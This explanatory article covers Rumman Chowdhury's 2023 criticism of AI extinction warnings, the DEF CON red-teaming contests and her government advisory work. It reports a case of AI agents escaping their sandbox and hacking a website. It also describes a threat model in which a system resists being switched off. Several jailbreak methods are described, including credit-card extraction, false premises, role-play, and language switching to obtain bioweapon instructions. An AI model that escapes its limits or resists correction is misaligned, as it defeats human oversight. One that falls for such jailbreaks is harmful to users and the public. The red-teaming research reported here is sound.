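# Rumman Chowdhury on existential risk, AI red-teaming and government AI safety work

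## Her criticism of existential-risk warnings in 2023

Rumman Chowdhury is an American data scientist and social scientist who works on "responsible AI", the practice of finding and reducing the harm AI systems do to people. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Rumman Chowdhury*, a short biography, lists two undergraduate degrees from MIT, a master's degree in quantitative methods from Columbia and a doctorate in political science from the University of California, San Diego. Around 2017 the consulting firm Accenture made her its first global lead for responsible AI, when, she told the business interview series Signal, "Nobody really knew what that meant." She left to found Parity, a start-up that audited other companies' algorithms, and Twitter then hired her to direct its META team (Machine Learning Ethics, Transparency and Accountability, unrelated to the company Meta).

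The team looked for bias in Twitter's systems. TIME credits her with leading research that found the company's algorithms disproportionately boosted right-wing news sources. Her job there ended in November 2022. O'Neil recounts in *Meet the AI Whisperer* (2023) that after Elon Musk took over the company, everyone on the team lost their job except one person, who moved to another department. Chowdhury became a fellow at Harvard's Berkman Klein Center and founded Humane Intelligence, a nonprofit that recruits members of the public to test AI systems.

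Chowdhury criticised these warnings in 2023, when people who worked on AI were arguing in public about which of its dangers mattered most. Some worried mainly about existential risk (x-risk), the risk that AI causes human extinction or permanently ruins humanity's future. Others worked on present harms, the damage that AI systems already do, such as discrimination, surveillance, false information and lost livelihoods. In March 2023 more than 1,000 researchers and technology leaders signed an open letter asking laboratories to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for six months. A one-sentence statement released on 30 May, which Goudarzi (2023) reported the same day, ranked "the risk of extinction from AI" with pandemics and nuclear war as a global priority. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton signed it, along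 with hundreds of others.

### What she said about existential risk

Chowdhury gave one of her fullest answers on existential risk in a podcast whose transcript R&G Insights Lab (2023) published that August. The host had asked how far people should worry about the AI of the movies. She said there were "documented facts and data" on algorithmic bias, harm to under-represented communities and effects on mental health, but "zero empirical evidence" that AI would "come alive and set off nuclear weapons". She added that there was evidence against the idea. OpenAI's system card for GPT-4, which describes the company's safety checks, reported a test for existential risk, and by her account the model could do nothing of the kind. She granted that future technologies might do many things, but tentatively concluded that people would do better to deal with present harms than to fret over "fantastical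 problems of tomorrow".

She made similar remarks elsewhere that year. In July she told POLITICO that her biggest fear was "the problems we already see today" turning up in machine-learning models (reprinted in Berkman Klein Center, 2023). In a second POLITICO excerpt on the center's site, she complained that the technology industry could be "ahistorical", since few of its problems were new. In December she told O'Neil that she had had to speak up at plenty of government meetings to say, "No, AI will not grow arms." O'Neil also paraphrases her as frustrated that so much of the worry about AI concerned a takeover of the world when under-represented groups were already suffering harm.

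That paraphrase comes close to calling existential risk a distraction, but the word "distraction" does not appear in her 2023 interviews with the Guardian, POLITICO, TIME and Marie Claire (where O'Neil's profile appeared). Attributing it to her means relying on other writers' framing. For example, Malik (2023) borrowed one of her terms in *Moral Outsourcing from Humans to Machines*, a newspaper column against "fantasy fears", but that complaint was his own.

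Her case was at least consistent, because she held extinction to the standard she applied to her own subject. In the same podcast she defined algorithmic bias strictly, as a systematic skew that an analyst must back with mathematics or, ideally, show in a model's output at scale, and she ruled out "my feelings about an algorithmic output". But this standard suits bias much better than extinction. Nobody can document an extinction in advance, and a failed test of GPT-4 applies only to GPT-4, while the signatories of the May statement were mostly worried about systems that nobody had yet built.

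She also chose an easy target. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) describes two routes to disaster in the research literature, neither of which requires a machine to come alive. In the first, people cause disaster by accident or malice, for instance by using AI to design a pathogen. In the second, a very capable system pursues a goal that its designers specified badly, and resists correction because it cannot reach that goal if someone switches it off.

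Chowdhury made her "zero empirical evidence" claim in 2023. In September 2026, Fortune (2026) described public alarm after OpenAI's agents escaped their sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain them, and hacked the website of the AI company Hugging Face. One break-in is very far from extinction, but it is a documented case of AI systems escaping the limits their makers had set, which is the sort of evidence she had said did not exist.

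### Moral outsourcing

Chowdhury's doubts about runaway AI had an older source than the GPT-4 system card. Some years earlier, in a TEDx talk, she had coined the phrase "moral outsourcing" for the habit of blaming machines for decisions that people made. In a July 2023 interview with Signal, she explained that it starts with anthropomorphism, which means describing or designing a machine as if it had human feelings, thoughts or intentions. People call the system "he" or "she", or say that it decides. Once they talk about the system as a kind of person, they overlook the choices of engineers and product managers when considering who is responsible and who is liable. The company can then blame the machine when something goes wrong, and Chowdhury thinks companies do this on purpose. She compares this to blaming a car for hitting a wall, when the fault lies with whoever built or drove it.

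Malik's column describes a case that can be used to test this argument. In November 2022, state police in Georgia stopped Randal Quran Reid, a young Black man driving into Atlanta, and arrested him on Louisiana warrants for two thefts in New Orleans. Reid had never been to Louisiana. The warrants were based only on a mistaken facial-recognition match, described in the paperwork as "a credible source". He spent six days in jail while his family paid for lawyers in two states.

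Saying that an algorithm picked the wrong man outsources responsibility for what people did. Engineers built the software and chose how to train it. A police force decided to use it. Somebody accepted the match without checking, somebody described it to a court as a credible source, and officers kept holding Reid after he told them they were wrong. Any of these people could have prevented or ended his detention. A court or legislature can hold each of them accountable, but it can do little to an algorithm.

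This view leads easily to distrust of sentences such as "AI could wipe out humanity", which blame a machine and mention no company. Chowdhury's answers to TIME in 2023 show the same suspicion. Asked what even experts get wrong, she named sentience and said she was amazed how many of them mistook a chat interface for a mind. She called AI "simply math, put into code" and said the people who build it cultivate a mystique to shut others out. Her biggest concern about how the world was adopting AI was "increased centralization of power and wealth". She said a small group of people, unrepresentative of the majority, was imposing its technology on everyone. This group, she said, had built its wealth on posts, pictures and book reviews that the public had put online for free, and was destroying the livelihoods of some of the same people.

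Moral outsourcing is a good account of blame but a less useful guide to danger. A car can kill without having intentions, and if a laboratory built a system it could not control, the laboratory would be at fault but the system would still be out of control. Swoboda and colleagues examine a similar view, which they call the Argument from Human Frailty. It holds that AI threatens humanity only where people are careless, unwise or malicious, that society already has good reason to curb those failings, and that it therefore has little need to study takeover scenarios. They reply that counting every possible disaster as a human failing makes the claim true by definition, and so empty. Someone still has to work out which failings lead to the worst outcomes, which may require studying the scenarios after all. They do not attribute the argument to Chowdhury, and she never explicitly drew its conclusion,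 though the way she talks leans towards it.

### The distraction argument

Other critics were blunter than Chowdhury. In June 2023, *Cohere CEO calls A.I. debates on human extinction ‘absurd use’* (Mollman, 2023) quoted Aidan Gomez, chief executive of the AI company Cohere, calling such debates an "absurd use of our time and the public's mind space". In September, Fortune (2023) quoted Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, as saying that existential risk had been "a completely bonkers distraction". Their impatience with the subject differed from Chowdhury's, since both men had built AI companies and she thought too much power was collecting in companies like theirs.

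The argument they were making runs as follows:

1. Public attention, money and political will are limited.
2. Talk of extinction draws on the same supply as work on present harms.
3. As talk of extinction grows, present harms therefore receive less than they otherwise would.

Her criticism differs from two others. Noema's *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* rested mainly on the claim that extinction is improbable. Seth Lazar, Jeremy Howard and Arvind Narayanan argued in *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023) that a "rogue human" with AI's help could probably do whatever a rogue AI might one day do, and much sooner.

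Hardly anyone disputes the first premise. The second is weaker than it looks, because a newspaper reader who starts worrying about extinction may spend less time on football, or may go on to read about biased algorithms as well. The argument therefore depends on the empirical question of whether present harms did in fact lose attention.

Swoboda and colleagues examined four ways critics had suggested this could have happened: extinction talk inflates investment, lets technology executives dominate policy debates, lets companies steer discussion towards the future, and leads legislators to focus there too. They found weak support for each. Investment in generative AI rose nearly eightfold in a year, to $25.2 billion, but the success of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation and probably also prompted much of the talk of extinction. Executives in other industries, including tobacco and energy, have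 dominated policy debates too, usually by playing down dangers. On legislation, California's governor Gavin Newsom signed several bills on deepfakes and similar matters but vetoed the one bill aimed at catastrophic risk.

Other evidence from 2023 supports the same conclusion. President Biden's executive order on AI, issued five months after the extinction statement, dealt with bias, fraud and job displacement. Google searches on AI ethics and related harms rose or held steady. Well-known critics such as Meredith Whittaker and Emily Bender gained Twitter followers faster. In August 2023 the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, $1.33 million over three years, compared with $570,000 over five years in 2021. The clearest counterevidence is the British government's AI safety summit that November, where three of the four roundtables on risk covered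 subjects close to existential risk. Swoboda and colleagues reply that international meetings naturally focus on global dangers, much as climate summits focus on warming and leave air pollution to national governments.

This is decent evidence that interest in present harms did not collapse, but poor evidence against a smaller loss. ChatGPT had raised interest in everything to do with AI, so research on bias could have grown while its share shrank, and nobody can observe what would have happened in 2023 without the extinction statement. Foundations also take months to approve a grant, so awards made that August are weak evidence about later years. Swoboda and colleagues concede that some trade-offs exist and that removing bias from training data, for example, might do nothing about extinction. One of them, Risto Uuk, works at the Future of Life Institute, which published the March letter,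 so a reader may want to discount their conclusions a little. Still, the people who said present harms were losing out needed to show it, and on this evidence they had not.

Brauner and Chan (2023), in *AI Poses Doomsday Risks*, took a different position. Both had helped to draft the May statement and gather signatures for it, and they argued that the two sets of problems have the same causes. One is that nobody knows how to make an AI system reliably do what its designers intend. They cite an American health system whose algorithm was meant to direct care to the patients who needed it most. The algorithm used past spending as a measure of need, and it discriminated against Black patients because the health system had historically spent less on them. The other cause is competition with too little accountability, which pushes companies to release systems before testing them properly. They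 argue that if AI systems become much more powerful, the same two problems could lead to people losing control of them.

Their remedies were democratic oversight of computing power and data, independent audits, human control over critical decisions, and more money for safety and for studying social effects. Chowdhury's list from late 2023 is very similar. When Duffy asked her in *Governing Artificial Intelligence* what AI governance most needed, she named transparency, accountability, a clear definition of algorithmic auditing and legal protection for outside testers. She objected to any system that decides on a person's quality of life without meaningful human input, and wanted every request for money to develop a new AI capability matched by equal investment in limiting the harm. She did not mention extinction. Audits for racial bias and audits for the ability to evade human control require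 the same legal right to inspect a company's systems, though the work differs and Brauner and Chan admit that the two agendas sometimes diverge.

Chowdhury said on the podcast that the evidence for present harms was strong, that there was no evidence for extinction, and that it made sense to begin with present harms. Her argument does not depend on whether the May statement led anyone to lose a grant, but evidence that the danger of extinction is real would weaken it.

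### What could change

Her 2023 estimate of the risk, the priority she gave it and her willingness to work with people who fear extinction could each change without the others. The estimate was very low, and would rise if she came to believe that AI systems might really escape human control. She could then think extinction fairly likely and still put biased medical software first, because it is injuring patients now. People can also want public money spent on preventing a disaster they think unlikely, as they do with asteroids. Cooperation depends on neither the estimate nor the priority, since two parties can back the same audit for different reasons, and she already sounded open to it. "There are very few fundamentally good or bad actors in the world," she told the Guardian in May 2023, in an interview that the Berkman Klein Center's *‘I do not think ethical surveillance can exist’* excerpts.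 She said that people follow incentives and that some problems need compromise among many centres of power. Within three months she was helping to run a public contest at the DEF CON hacker convention to break chatbots from several companies, including OpenAI and Google, whose AI chiefs had both signed the extinction statement.

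## The 2023 public red-teaming contest at DEF CON

The contest was called the Generative Red Team Challenge (GRT). Red-teaming means testing a system by trying to make it fail or break its rules. Armies and computer-security firms had done it for decades, mostly in private. Chowdhury first tried something similar in public in 2021, when her team took one of Twitter's algorithms to DEF CON and offered money to anyone who could find bias in it.

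### The bias bounty of 2021

From 2018 Twitter cropped photographs in timelines with an algorithm trained on data about where people look first in a picture. The algorithm scored every part of a photograph for how likely it was to catch the eye, and centred the crop on the highest-scoring point. In September 2020 Colin Madland, a white doctoral student, tweeted that it favoured his face over a Black colleague's, and other users began running their own tests. (Twitter later dated the complaints to October, but Tech Brew's *How Twitter decided to open up its image-cropping algorithm to the public* (2021) traces them to the weekend after 18 September.) Twitter first replied, in *Transparency around image cropping and changes to come*, that its analyses so far had shown no racial or gender bias, and promised to look again.

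*Image Cropping on Twitter* (Yee, Tantipongpipat and Mishra, 2021) described the second look, which found bias. The researchers used photographs of celebrities whose race and gender were on public record. They placed two photographs side by side, one from each of two groups, noted which contained the point the algorithm scored highest, and repeated this 10,000 times for each pair of groups. A neutral algorithm would have split the results evenly. Twitter reported in *Sharing learnings about our image cropping algorithm* (2021) that the algorithm chose women over men 8 percentage points more often than an even split, and white people over Black people 4 points more often. The widest gap was between white women and Black men, with the algorithm choosing the women 63.5 per cent of the time. Users had also complained that it cropped to women's bodies, but in a small sample only about three images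 in a hundred missed the head, for men and women alike, and those crops usually centred on something like a jersey number.

Yee and colleagues also showed how a small bias could have a large effect. Two faces in a group photograph often had almost identical scores, but the algorithm used only the higher score, so a tiny difference could crop a person out, and everyone who posted the picture got the same crop. They argued that even a perfectly balanced algorithm would take away people's choice of how to appear, and recommended dropping it. In May 2021 Twitter began showing standard photographs uncropped. Chowdhury joined the company while the study was under way and did not co-author it.

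She had the idea for the follow-up at DEF CON about three years earlier, and her team had roughly four weeks to organise it. It was a bias bounty, a contest that rewards outsiders for finding discriminatory behaviour in an AI system, modelled on the "bug bounties" that companies pay for security flaws. Twitter ran it from 30 July to 6 August (Twitter, 2021). Entrants had the cropping code and wrote their own assessments of the harm it could do. First prize went to Bogdan Kulynych, a researcher at the Swiss university EPFL. He ran faces through beauty filters and found that the algorithm preferred slimmer, younger and lighter-skinned ones, according to Engadget's *Twitter's AI bounty program reveals bias toward young, pretty white people*. Other winners found that it rarely chose people in wheelchairs and favoured English text over Arabic in memes.

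The Algorithmic Justice League liked that the scoring rules rewarded entrants for explaining why a bias would hurt a community, but it objected to the extra points for harms that affected more people. Sasha Costanza-Chock, its research director, said this would discourage work on small groups such as trans people, who sometimes suffer the worst harms. Tech Brew pointed out that the bounty had depended on executives choosing to allow it.

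### From one algorithm to eight chatbots

The organizers of the 2023 contest described it as a continuation of the Twitter bounty. AI Village, a group of hackers and data scientists, hosted both events at DEF CON. In its announcement, AI Village (2023) wrote that the bounty had "grown into" Humane Intelligence, which Chowdhury had founded with Jutta Williams, who had run the bounty with her.

The idea of a contest to break generative AI came from Sven Cattell, the founder of AI Village. In the group's *Generative Red Team Recap*, he traces it to DEF CON in 2022, where he set up image generators for visitors to break. A few companies were interested until ChatGPT came out that November and users began posting its failures online. The companies' lawyers and communications staff then saw the hackers as more people out to embarrass them, and by the end of January 2023 Cattell had decided to cancel.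 Austin Carson, founder of the nonprofit SeedAI, revived the plan with a trial for 30 community college students at the South by Southwest festival in March. White House officials liked the trial, the companies came back, and Chowdhury agreed to lead the design of the challenges.

According to Cattell, the three organisers were in place by the end of March, two months before the extinction statement. Chowdhury's part in the contest is therefore unlikely to have been a response to the people who signed it.

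The method had also changed since 2021. Entrants to the bounty had a week to test a single algorithm and could see its source code, so they could run a proper experiment, while GRT participants had a chat window and less than an hour. The 2021 entries came much closer to meeting Chowdhury's strict definition of algorithmic bias than one offensive reply from a chatbot could. The GRT kept the principle that people outside a company should be able to test its systems and be rewarded for it.

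### How the contest worked

Anthropic, Cohere, Google, Hugging Face, Meta, NVIDIA, OpenAI and Stability AI supplied models, and Microsoft also took part. Scale AI, whose customers already included most of these companies, built the testing platform. The White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New Actions to Promote Responsible AI Innovation* (2023) announced the plan on 4 May, the day Vice President Kamala Harris met the heads of Alphabet, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI. Cohere and Meta joined the contest later.

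Each participant had 50 minutes at one of 156 laptops to attempt as many of the 21 challenges as they could. They did not know whose model they were using, because the organisers had agreed with the companies to hide the names.

The most popular challenge was to make a model reveal a credit card number it had been told to keep secret. CyberScoop's *Fifty minutes to hack ChatGPT* describes how Scott Kennedy, a security consultant, asked a model for any 16-digit numbers it held. When it replied that there were too many, he asked for those beginning with 4147, and it produced what looked like a set of Visa numbers. Participants who thought they had succeeded submitted the conversation through Scale's platform. If graders accepted it, independent judges reviewed it and awarded points on a leaderboard. The credit card challenge should have been easy to grade, since a chatbot can make up plausible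 digits but only the hidden number would count. The top three scorers each won a graphics processor worth about $4,500. Cody Ho, a Stanford student, came first with 510 points from 21 accepted submissions.

Other challenges were much harder to judge. One was to make a model assert that some group of people was less valuable than others. A participant got a model to say that doctors had more value than other professions, and some judges thought the model was only describing the profession's value to society. Chowdhury, who was also judging, thought the model had failed, because "Who gets to be a doctor is not decided randomly". Cattell had a similar problem at a July trial at Howard University, where he could not grade several submissions because he lacked the cultural background. He concluded that final grades needed more than one person.

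The organisers counted 2,244 participants over two and a half days, according to their Business Wire release, *More Than 2,200 Participants Exchange More Than 165,000 Messages*. Participants exchanged 164,208 messages with the models in 17,469 conversations, so the headline's "more than 165,000" is slightly too high. TIME reported "some 4,000 hackers" without explaining the figure. It may have come from an earlier estimate, since *Generative Red Team Challenge Opens Next Friday at DEF CON 31*, published on Business Wire a week before the event, said the organisers expected more than 3,000. The figure of 2,244 is more likely to be right because it is a count of individual users.

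### What the challenges tested

The organisers built the challenges around the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, a set of five non-binding principles that the White House had published in 2022. Their slides, *Generative Red Team Challenge*, list one or more principles beside each challenge. Grouped by type of risk, the 21 challenges look like this:

| Type of risk | What participants tried to make a model do | Blueprint principles | Conversations |
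|---|---|---|---|
| False information | Get sums wrong, contradict itself, invent places or laws, or give false facts about people, politics, the economy or citizens' rights | Safety and effectiveness; algorithmic discrimination | 5,957 |
| Discrimination | Rank or stereotype groups, excuse human rights violations, treat groups inconsistently, or do harm in one language that it would not do in English | Algorithmic discrimination; safety and effectiveness | 2,627 |
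| Dangerous instructions | Explain how to watch someone secretly, or give any harmful response, using known or new tricks | Privacy; safety and effectiveness; algorithmic discrimination; notice and explanation | 2,435 |
| Privacy | Reveal the hidden credit card number | Privacy | 2,350 |
| False claims about itself | Claim to be human or to hold a professional qualification | Notice and explanation | 2,117 |
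| Security | Grant administrator rights, or recommend bad security practice | Safety and effectiveness | 1,983 |

Some of the matches are loose. The slides put false economic information under safety and false political information under discrimination, for no obvious reason. The release mentions all five principles, but the slides leave out the one that says people should be able to opt out of an automated system and reach a human being. That depends on how an organisation uses a system, so nobody could have tested it by typing prompts.

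None of the challenges tested for loss of control or any other specific route to extinction. The "A.I. sentience" challenge asked participants to make a model claim to be human or deny that any language model was present. This tested whether a chatbot would mislead its users, a worry that fits Chowdhury's complaints about anthropomorphism. In the administrator challenge, the model played a company's systems administrator and the participant played an employee who had to persuade it to grant administrator rights, so the danger was a person misusing the model. The open-ended challenges came closest because, although no challenge required instructions for a biological weapon, a "harmful response" could have included them. TIME gave a recipe for anthrax as an example of rule-breaking.

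Chowdhury could therefore design the contest without changing her mind about extinction, and people with other worries could still find it useful. An article carried by ITPro Today quotes Cem Anil, who worked on alignment science at Anthropic, as saying that language models could not yet cause catastrophic harm but that this might change. He thought events like the GRT could help developers prepare for a time when vulnerabilities would have much worse consequences. He and Chowdhury wanted the same kind of event for different reasons.

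### What the participants found

Chowdhury, Cattell and three co-authors published the main results in a 2024 report, whose summary appears in OODA Loop's *Findings from the DEFCON31 AI Village Inaugural Generative AI Red Team Challenge* (2024). Participants did best at making models get sums wrong and describe places that do not exist; judges accepted 76 per cent and 61 per cent of these submissions respectively. More than half of the submissions to the credit card and administrator challenges succeeded, as did 45 per cent of those for false legal information. Only 24 per cent of attempts to make a model call one group less valuable than another succeeded, and 20 per cent of attempts to make one excuse human rights violations.

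These figures are shares of the attempts that people chose to submit, so they do not measure how often chatbots fail. Most conversations were never submitted. The slides list 6,384 submissions and 2,702 acceptances, which is 42 per cent (the slides give 45.39 per cent, perhaps because some submissions went ungraded). Accepted submissions come to about 15 per cent of all conversations, and the people in those conversations were trying to make the chatbots fail.

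The best strategy was to start from a false premise. One participant asked how Qatar being the biggest iron producer affected the world economy, and the chatbot described Qatar's "large reserves of high-quality iron ore", although Qatar is not a significant producer. Telling a model to ignore its previous instructions failed in all 580 attempts. The evidence on role-play is mixed. ITPro Today reported that familiar tricks, such as asking a chatbot to play a kindly grandmother, mostly failed, while the report's summary lists role-play among the successful strategies. Perhaps new scenarios worked better than well-known ones. One student got a model to write a love song to the Holocaust by telling it that it was playing Hitler in a musical.

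Chowdhury concluded that companies, critics and regulators should perhaps worry less about elaborate hacks and more about chatbots confirming what users already believe. The finding is useful because someone with a mistaken belief may ask the sort of question that worked at DEF CON without meaning any harm.

### Criticism and replies

Even people who took part thought the field lacked standards. Seraphina Goldfarb-Tarrant, head of safety at Cohere and later a co-author of the 2024 report, told CyberScoop that red-teaming for language models was "super poorly defined". People can ask a chatbot about anything, so it is hard to list in advance what should count as failure. Chowdhury agreed that defining failure was a matter of values, and compared it to the trouble social media companies have had deciding which speech to allow. The organisers said that somebody had to start, and Carson called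 red-teaming "an industry waiting to be built".

A deeper objection is that the contest tested the wrong thing. For *Red-Teaming in the Public Interest* (2025), Singh, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues interviewed 26 people and observed three public events. They found that most red-teaming of generative AI consisted of typing prompts, whereas military and security red teams also examine the organisation behind a system. One security practitioner told them the job was to tell a client that it needed a risk assessment, "not to attack models". Singh and colleagues also complained that public events let people test finished products but gave them no say in what companies built. Chowdhury should find this uncomfortable, since she uses the idea of moral outsourcing to direct attention to the people who make decisions, and a contest that scores a chatbot's replies leaves those people out. Singh and colleagues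 did think the events were good at teaching the public how AI systems fail.

The contest was also better at finding single failures than at showing a pattern. The organisers replied that a large collection of conversations could help researchers separate systemic harms from rare ones. That is true in principle, but the contest's design made it difficult. The data did not identify the companies, and the eight models were not comparable because some were research versions with little safety training, while others had extra layers of protection. A buyer could not use a success rate averaged over all eight to decide which model to avoid.

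The arrangement suited the companies, which could appear beside the White House at a safety event with little risk of coming last in a public ranking. NVIDIA's *Strength in Numbers*, a blog post from the week of the contest, advertised the company's guardrails product as part of the test. Staff from Google and Cohere helped write the 2024 report, and the companies saw it before publication. The authors replied that they had done the analysis independently and that partners in civil society and government had also seen the report in advance. But Cattell told CyberScoop, "We have agreements that are more constraining than I'd like."

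Publicity does not fully explain why the companies took part. They had backed away a few months earlier because they feared bad press, and joined only after the White House became involved. Michael Sellitto, a policy official at Anthropic, said a company could not red-team at that scale internally and needed people with different backgrounds. Chowdhury made a similar argument in 2024. She welcomed President Biden's requirement that companies test their most advanced systems, but said public events brought in perspectives that professional teams usually lack.

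### The 2024 contest and after

AI Village's next contest, in August 2024, addressed some of these complaints. Participants attacked one named model, OLMo, which the Allen Institute for AI had released openly. They tested it against its model card, which describes what a model should do and where it falls short. Entrants could no longer rely on a single bad answer and had to show that their prompts were statistically likely to produce bad outputs, according to *Revisiting AI Red-Teaming* (2024), from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET).

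In an article for CSET, Colin Shea-Blymyer, who won the prize for best single submission, described the difference between a single break in a model's defences and a major flaw. He earned a bounty for a single break by switching between Japanese, computer code and Korean to get the model to explain how to carry out a biological attack with Botox. He then asked for help with laws that did not exist, such as an "AI Sanitation Bill" in Nevada, and the model readily summarised them. The judges wanted 20 different prompts before they would treat this as a major flaw, and he supplied them. The organisers then added a warning about professional advice to the model card.

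This was a clear improvement, and closer to the standard of evidence Chowdhury had set for bias. One drawback was that on the second day the organisers required submissions in English, because the judges had trouble grading Japanese and Korean. The 2023 contest, by contrast, had included a separate challenge for failures in other languages. Shea-Blymyer still thought red-teaming was "very ad-hoc".

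Since then, specialists have mostly treated public red-teaming as useful but insufficient. *Reality Check* (2025) recommends it alongside expert testing, because ordinary users find failures that experts do not anticipate, especially across languages and cultures. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) repeats the complaint that red-teaming has become too narrowly technical. Microsoft's red team, in *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025), acknowledged "a healthy dose of skepticism" about whether current methods work.

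The contests have also grown. In spring 2025 the security company Gray Swan and the UK AI Security Institute ran one for AI agents, systems that carry out tasks for a user. Gray Swan (2025) counted 1.8 million attempts against 22 models, and 62,000 of the attempts, or about 3 per cent, succeeded. People still disagree about what such contests should look for. When OpenAI ran its own contest, Tech Policy Press' *What OpenAI's Latest Red-Teaming Challenge Reveals* argued that hypothetical worst cases should not overshadow harms already happening, and asked the company to disclose more about what it did with the findings.

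## Her work with governments and public bodies

In April 2023, before she held any US government post and while she was helping to plan the DEF CON contest, Chowdhury published an essay in WIRED calling for a global body to govern generative AI. In an excerpt published by the Berkman Klein Center, she argued that the technology brought "social, economic, and political disruptions" too large for any one government, and that companies were unwilling or unable to deal with them.

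### What she asked for in 2023

She returned to the idea in June in *Artificial intelligence doesn't have to be inhumane*, an opinion piece for The Hill written with Sue Hendrickson, the Berkman Klein Center's executive director. They began with the "doomers" who warn of extinction and of AI setting off nuclear weapons, and replied that "life isn't a movie". Their own worst case was a world that pursues technological growth however much it harms people. They thought parts of it had already arrived: workers urinated in bottles to keep up with schedules set by software, a company fired Army veterans by automated email, and people in the Philippines, India and Africa earned less than $2 an hour to filter disturbing material out of AI products, work known to cause post-traumatic stress disorder. Chowdhury and Hendrickson proposed an independent global body with a mission of "human flourishing",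 which they admitted sounded vague and far-fetched but thought a fair match for the AI companies' goal of artificial general intelligence.

Chowdhury was more specific before the House Science Committee on 22 June. (Her text carries the date 22 July, but the official record, the House Committee on Science, Space, and Technology's *Artificial Intelligence* (2023), has the June date.) Chowdhury (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence*, her written testimony, asked Congress for four things:

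1. Access to AI models for independent researchers and auditors.
2. Money and legal protection for outside red-teamers, whom companies could otherwise sue.
3. A US "Office of Responsible Use of Technology" to lend staff and expertise to existing regulators.
4. A global governance organisation, which the United States would help to set up and join.

She already sat on the board of the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, a British counterpart to the third. She compared the fourth to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, and noted that Sam Altman had asked Congress for something similar in May. Governments, companies and civil society would have seats. The body would take on only the biggest cross-border problems and would have "some degree of enforceability where appropriate". She did not say in her testimony what it would enforce or against whom.

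She suggested deciding what belonged on its agenda by asking, "What is the climate change of AI?", meaning a problem too big for any single company, country or group. Most of the harms in the Hill essay fail this test. A country can ban automated dismissal or harsh work quotas with an ordinary labour law. Underpaid moderators are a better example, since companies in one country send the work to people in another. An AI system that escaped human control would also pass, but she and Hendrickson had just dismissed that scenario. The harms they listed were mostly to workers and consumers, although her model came from nuclear weapons and her test from climate change.

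In December she testified again, to a House Oversight subcommittee, about President Biden's executive order on AI. Chowdhury (2023), in *White House Policy on AI*, urged Congress to fund the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal measurement agency, and to keep the proposed US AI Safety Institute there. She said the institute had to cover "societal impact, bias and discrimination, as well as broader considerations of future risks". She still put present harms first, saying that violations of civil rights by AI systems "MUST be addressed immediately", but she now wanted one institute to handle both present harms and future risks. She also wanted agencies to show, before adopting an AI system in a high-risk area, that it worked better than spending the same money on improving what they already had.

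### Science Envoy for AI

The State Department announced its science envoys for 2024 on 13 March, according to the Dhaka Tribune's *Bangladeshi-origin Rumman Chowdhury named US science envoy for 2024* (2024). Chowdhury was the envoy for AI, and the others worked on fusion energy, space and the oceans.

The job is a kind of scientific diplomacy in which envoys use their contacts to find openings for international cooperation and report back to the department, according to MeriTalk. The Meridian International Center's *U.S. Science Envoy Program* lists 30 envoys and 60 countries since 2010. Envoys travel as private citizens, UNB reported, so Chowdhury presumably did not have to defend official policy. The department chose her for her expertise in AI and did not specify which risks she should address, so she did not need to take a position on extinction and could talk about bias, auditing or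 anything else in her field.

Chowdhury's post as US Science Envoy for AI seems to have ended quietly. Her biography at Tech Policy Press now says she "was" the first person to hold it. Williams reported in *US State Department Names New Science Envoys* that the 2018 envoys had one-year terms. However, the department extended the terms of three envoys from the 2023 group.

### The Homeland Security board

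Six weeks after that announcement, Chowdhury joined a Department of Homeland Security board on AI safety and security. The department's *Establishment of the Artificial Intelligence Safety and Security Board* (2024) gave it the narrow purpose of advising the secretary on the use of AI in critical infrastructure, meaning power grids, pipelines, transport and internet services. According to the department's announcement, carried by SecurityInfoWatch, the board was also to recommend ways to prevent and prepare for AI-related disruptions to critical services.

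This mandate falls between the two sides of the 2023 argument. A long failure of the power grid could kill a great many people without threatening the species. The board's scope included "emergent risks", so a member could have raised loss of control, but the notice did not mention extinction, and members did not have to believe in that risk to serve. Chowdhury's statement on joining, also in SecurityInfoWatch, was about ensuring that AI brought "equitable and tangible benefits" to all Americans.

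The board's 22 members included Altman, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Jensen Huang of NVIDIA and the heads of Alphabet, IBM, Delta and Northrop Grumman. Four of the companies that had supplied models for DEF CON were represented. A few members came from civil rights groups, including Maya Wiley of the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights. The Record reported that the board would first meet in May and then every quarter.

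It was much weaker than the enforceable body Chowdhury had described to Congress. Its duties were "solely advisory", and members served at the secretary's pleasure. The secretary also exempted it from the Federal Advisory Committee Act, which generally requires such committees to meet in public and open their records to inspection. The exemption makes it hard for outsiders to learn what Chowdhury argued there or whether anyone took her advice.

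She had less than nine months to make her case before the acting secretary of homeland security, Benjamine Huffman, dismissed everyone on the department's advisory committees on 20 January 2025, the day Donald Trump returned to office. He cited a "commitment to eliminating the misuse of resources", according to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *DHS terminates all advisory committee members*. Pandagle's *DHS Director Puts a Stop on All Advisory Committee Membership* named the AI board among those affected. In a letter of 29 January, the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee (2025) called the dismissals "brash and shortsighted" and asked the new secretary, Kristi Noem, to reinstate the members. In March, Noem instead abolished the board through the department's *Notice of Termination of Discretionary Federal Advisory Committees* (2025).

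### Testing with NIST

Chowdhury's work with NIST is better documented. She helped design Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA), a programme the agency launched in spring 2024. *The NIST Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA) Pilot Evaluation Plan* (Schwartz, Fiscus et al., 2024) lists her among its ten co-authors, as a NIST associate. Another co-author was Kyra Yee, first author of Twitter's image-cropping study.

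NIST did not want to test chatbots on real private data or weapons information, so the planners used harmless substitutes. In the first test, a chatbot failed if it revealed what happened in a television series after a chosen episode, or if it refused to discuss the earlier episodes. This stood in for keeping information about "dangerous biological materials" from people who should not have it. In the second, a meal planner failed if it suggested nuts to someone with a nut allergy, which stood in for systems that work worse for some groups than for others. In the third, a travel planner failed if it confidently gave false information, such as directions for driving from San Diego to Honolulu.

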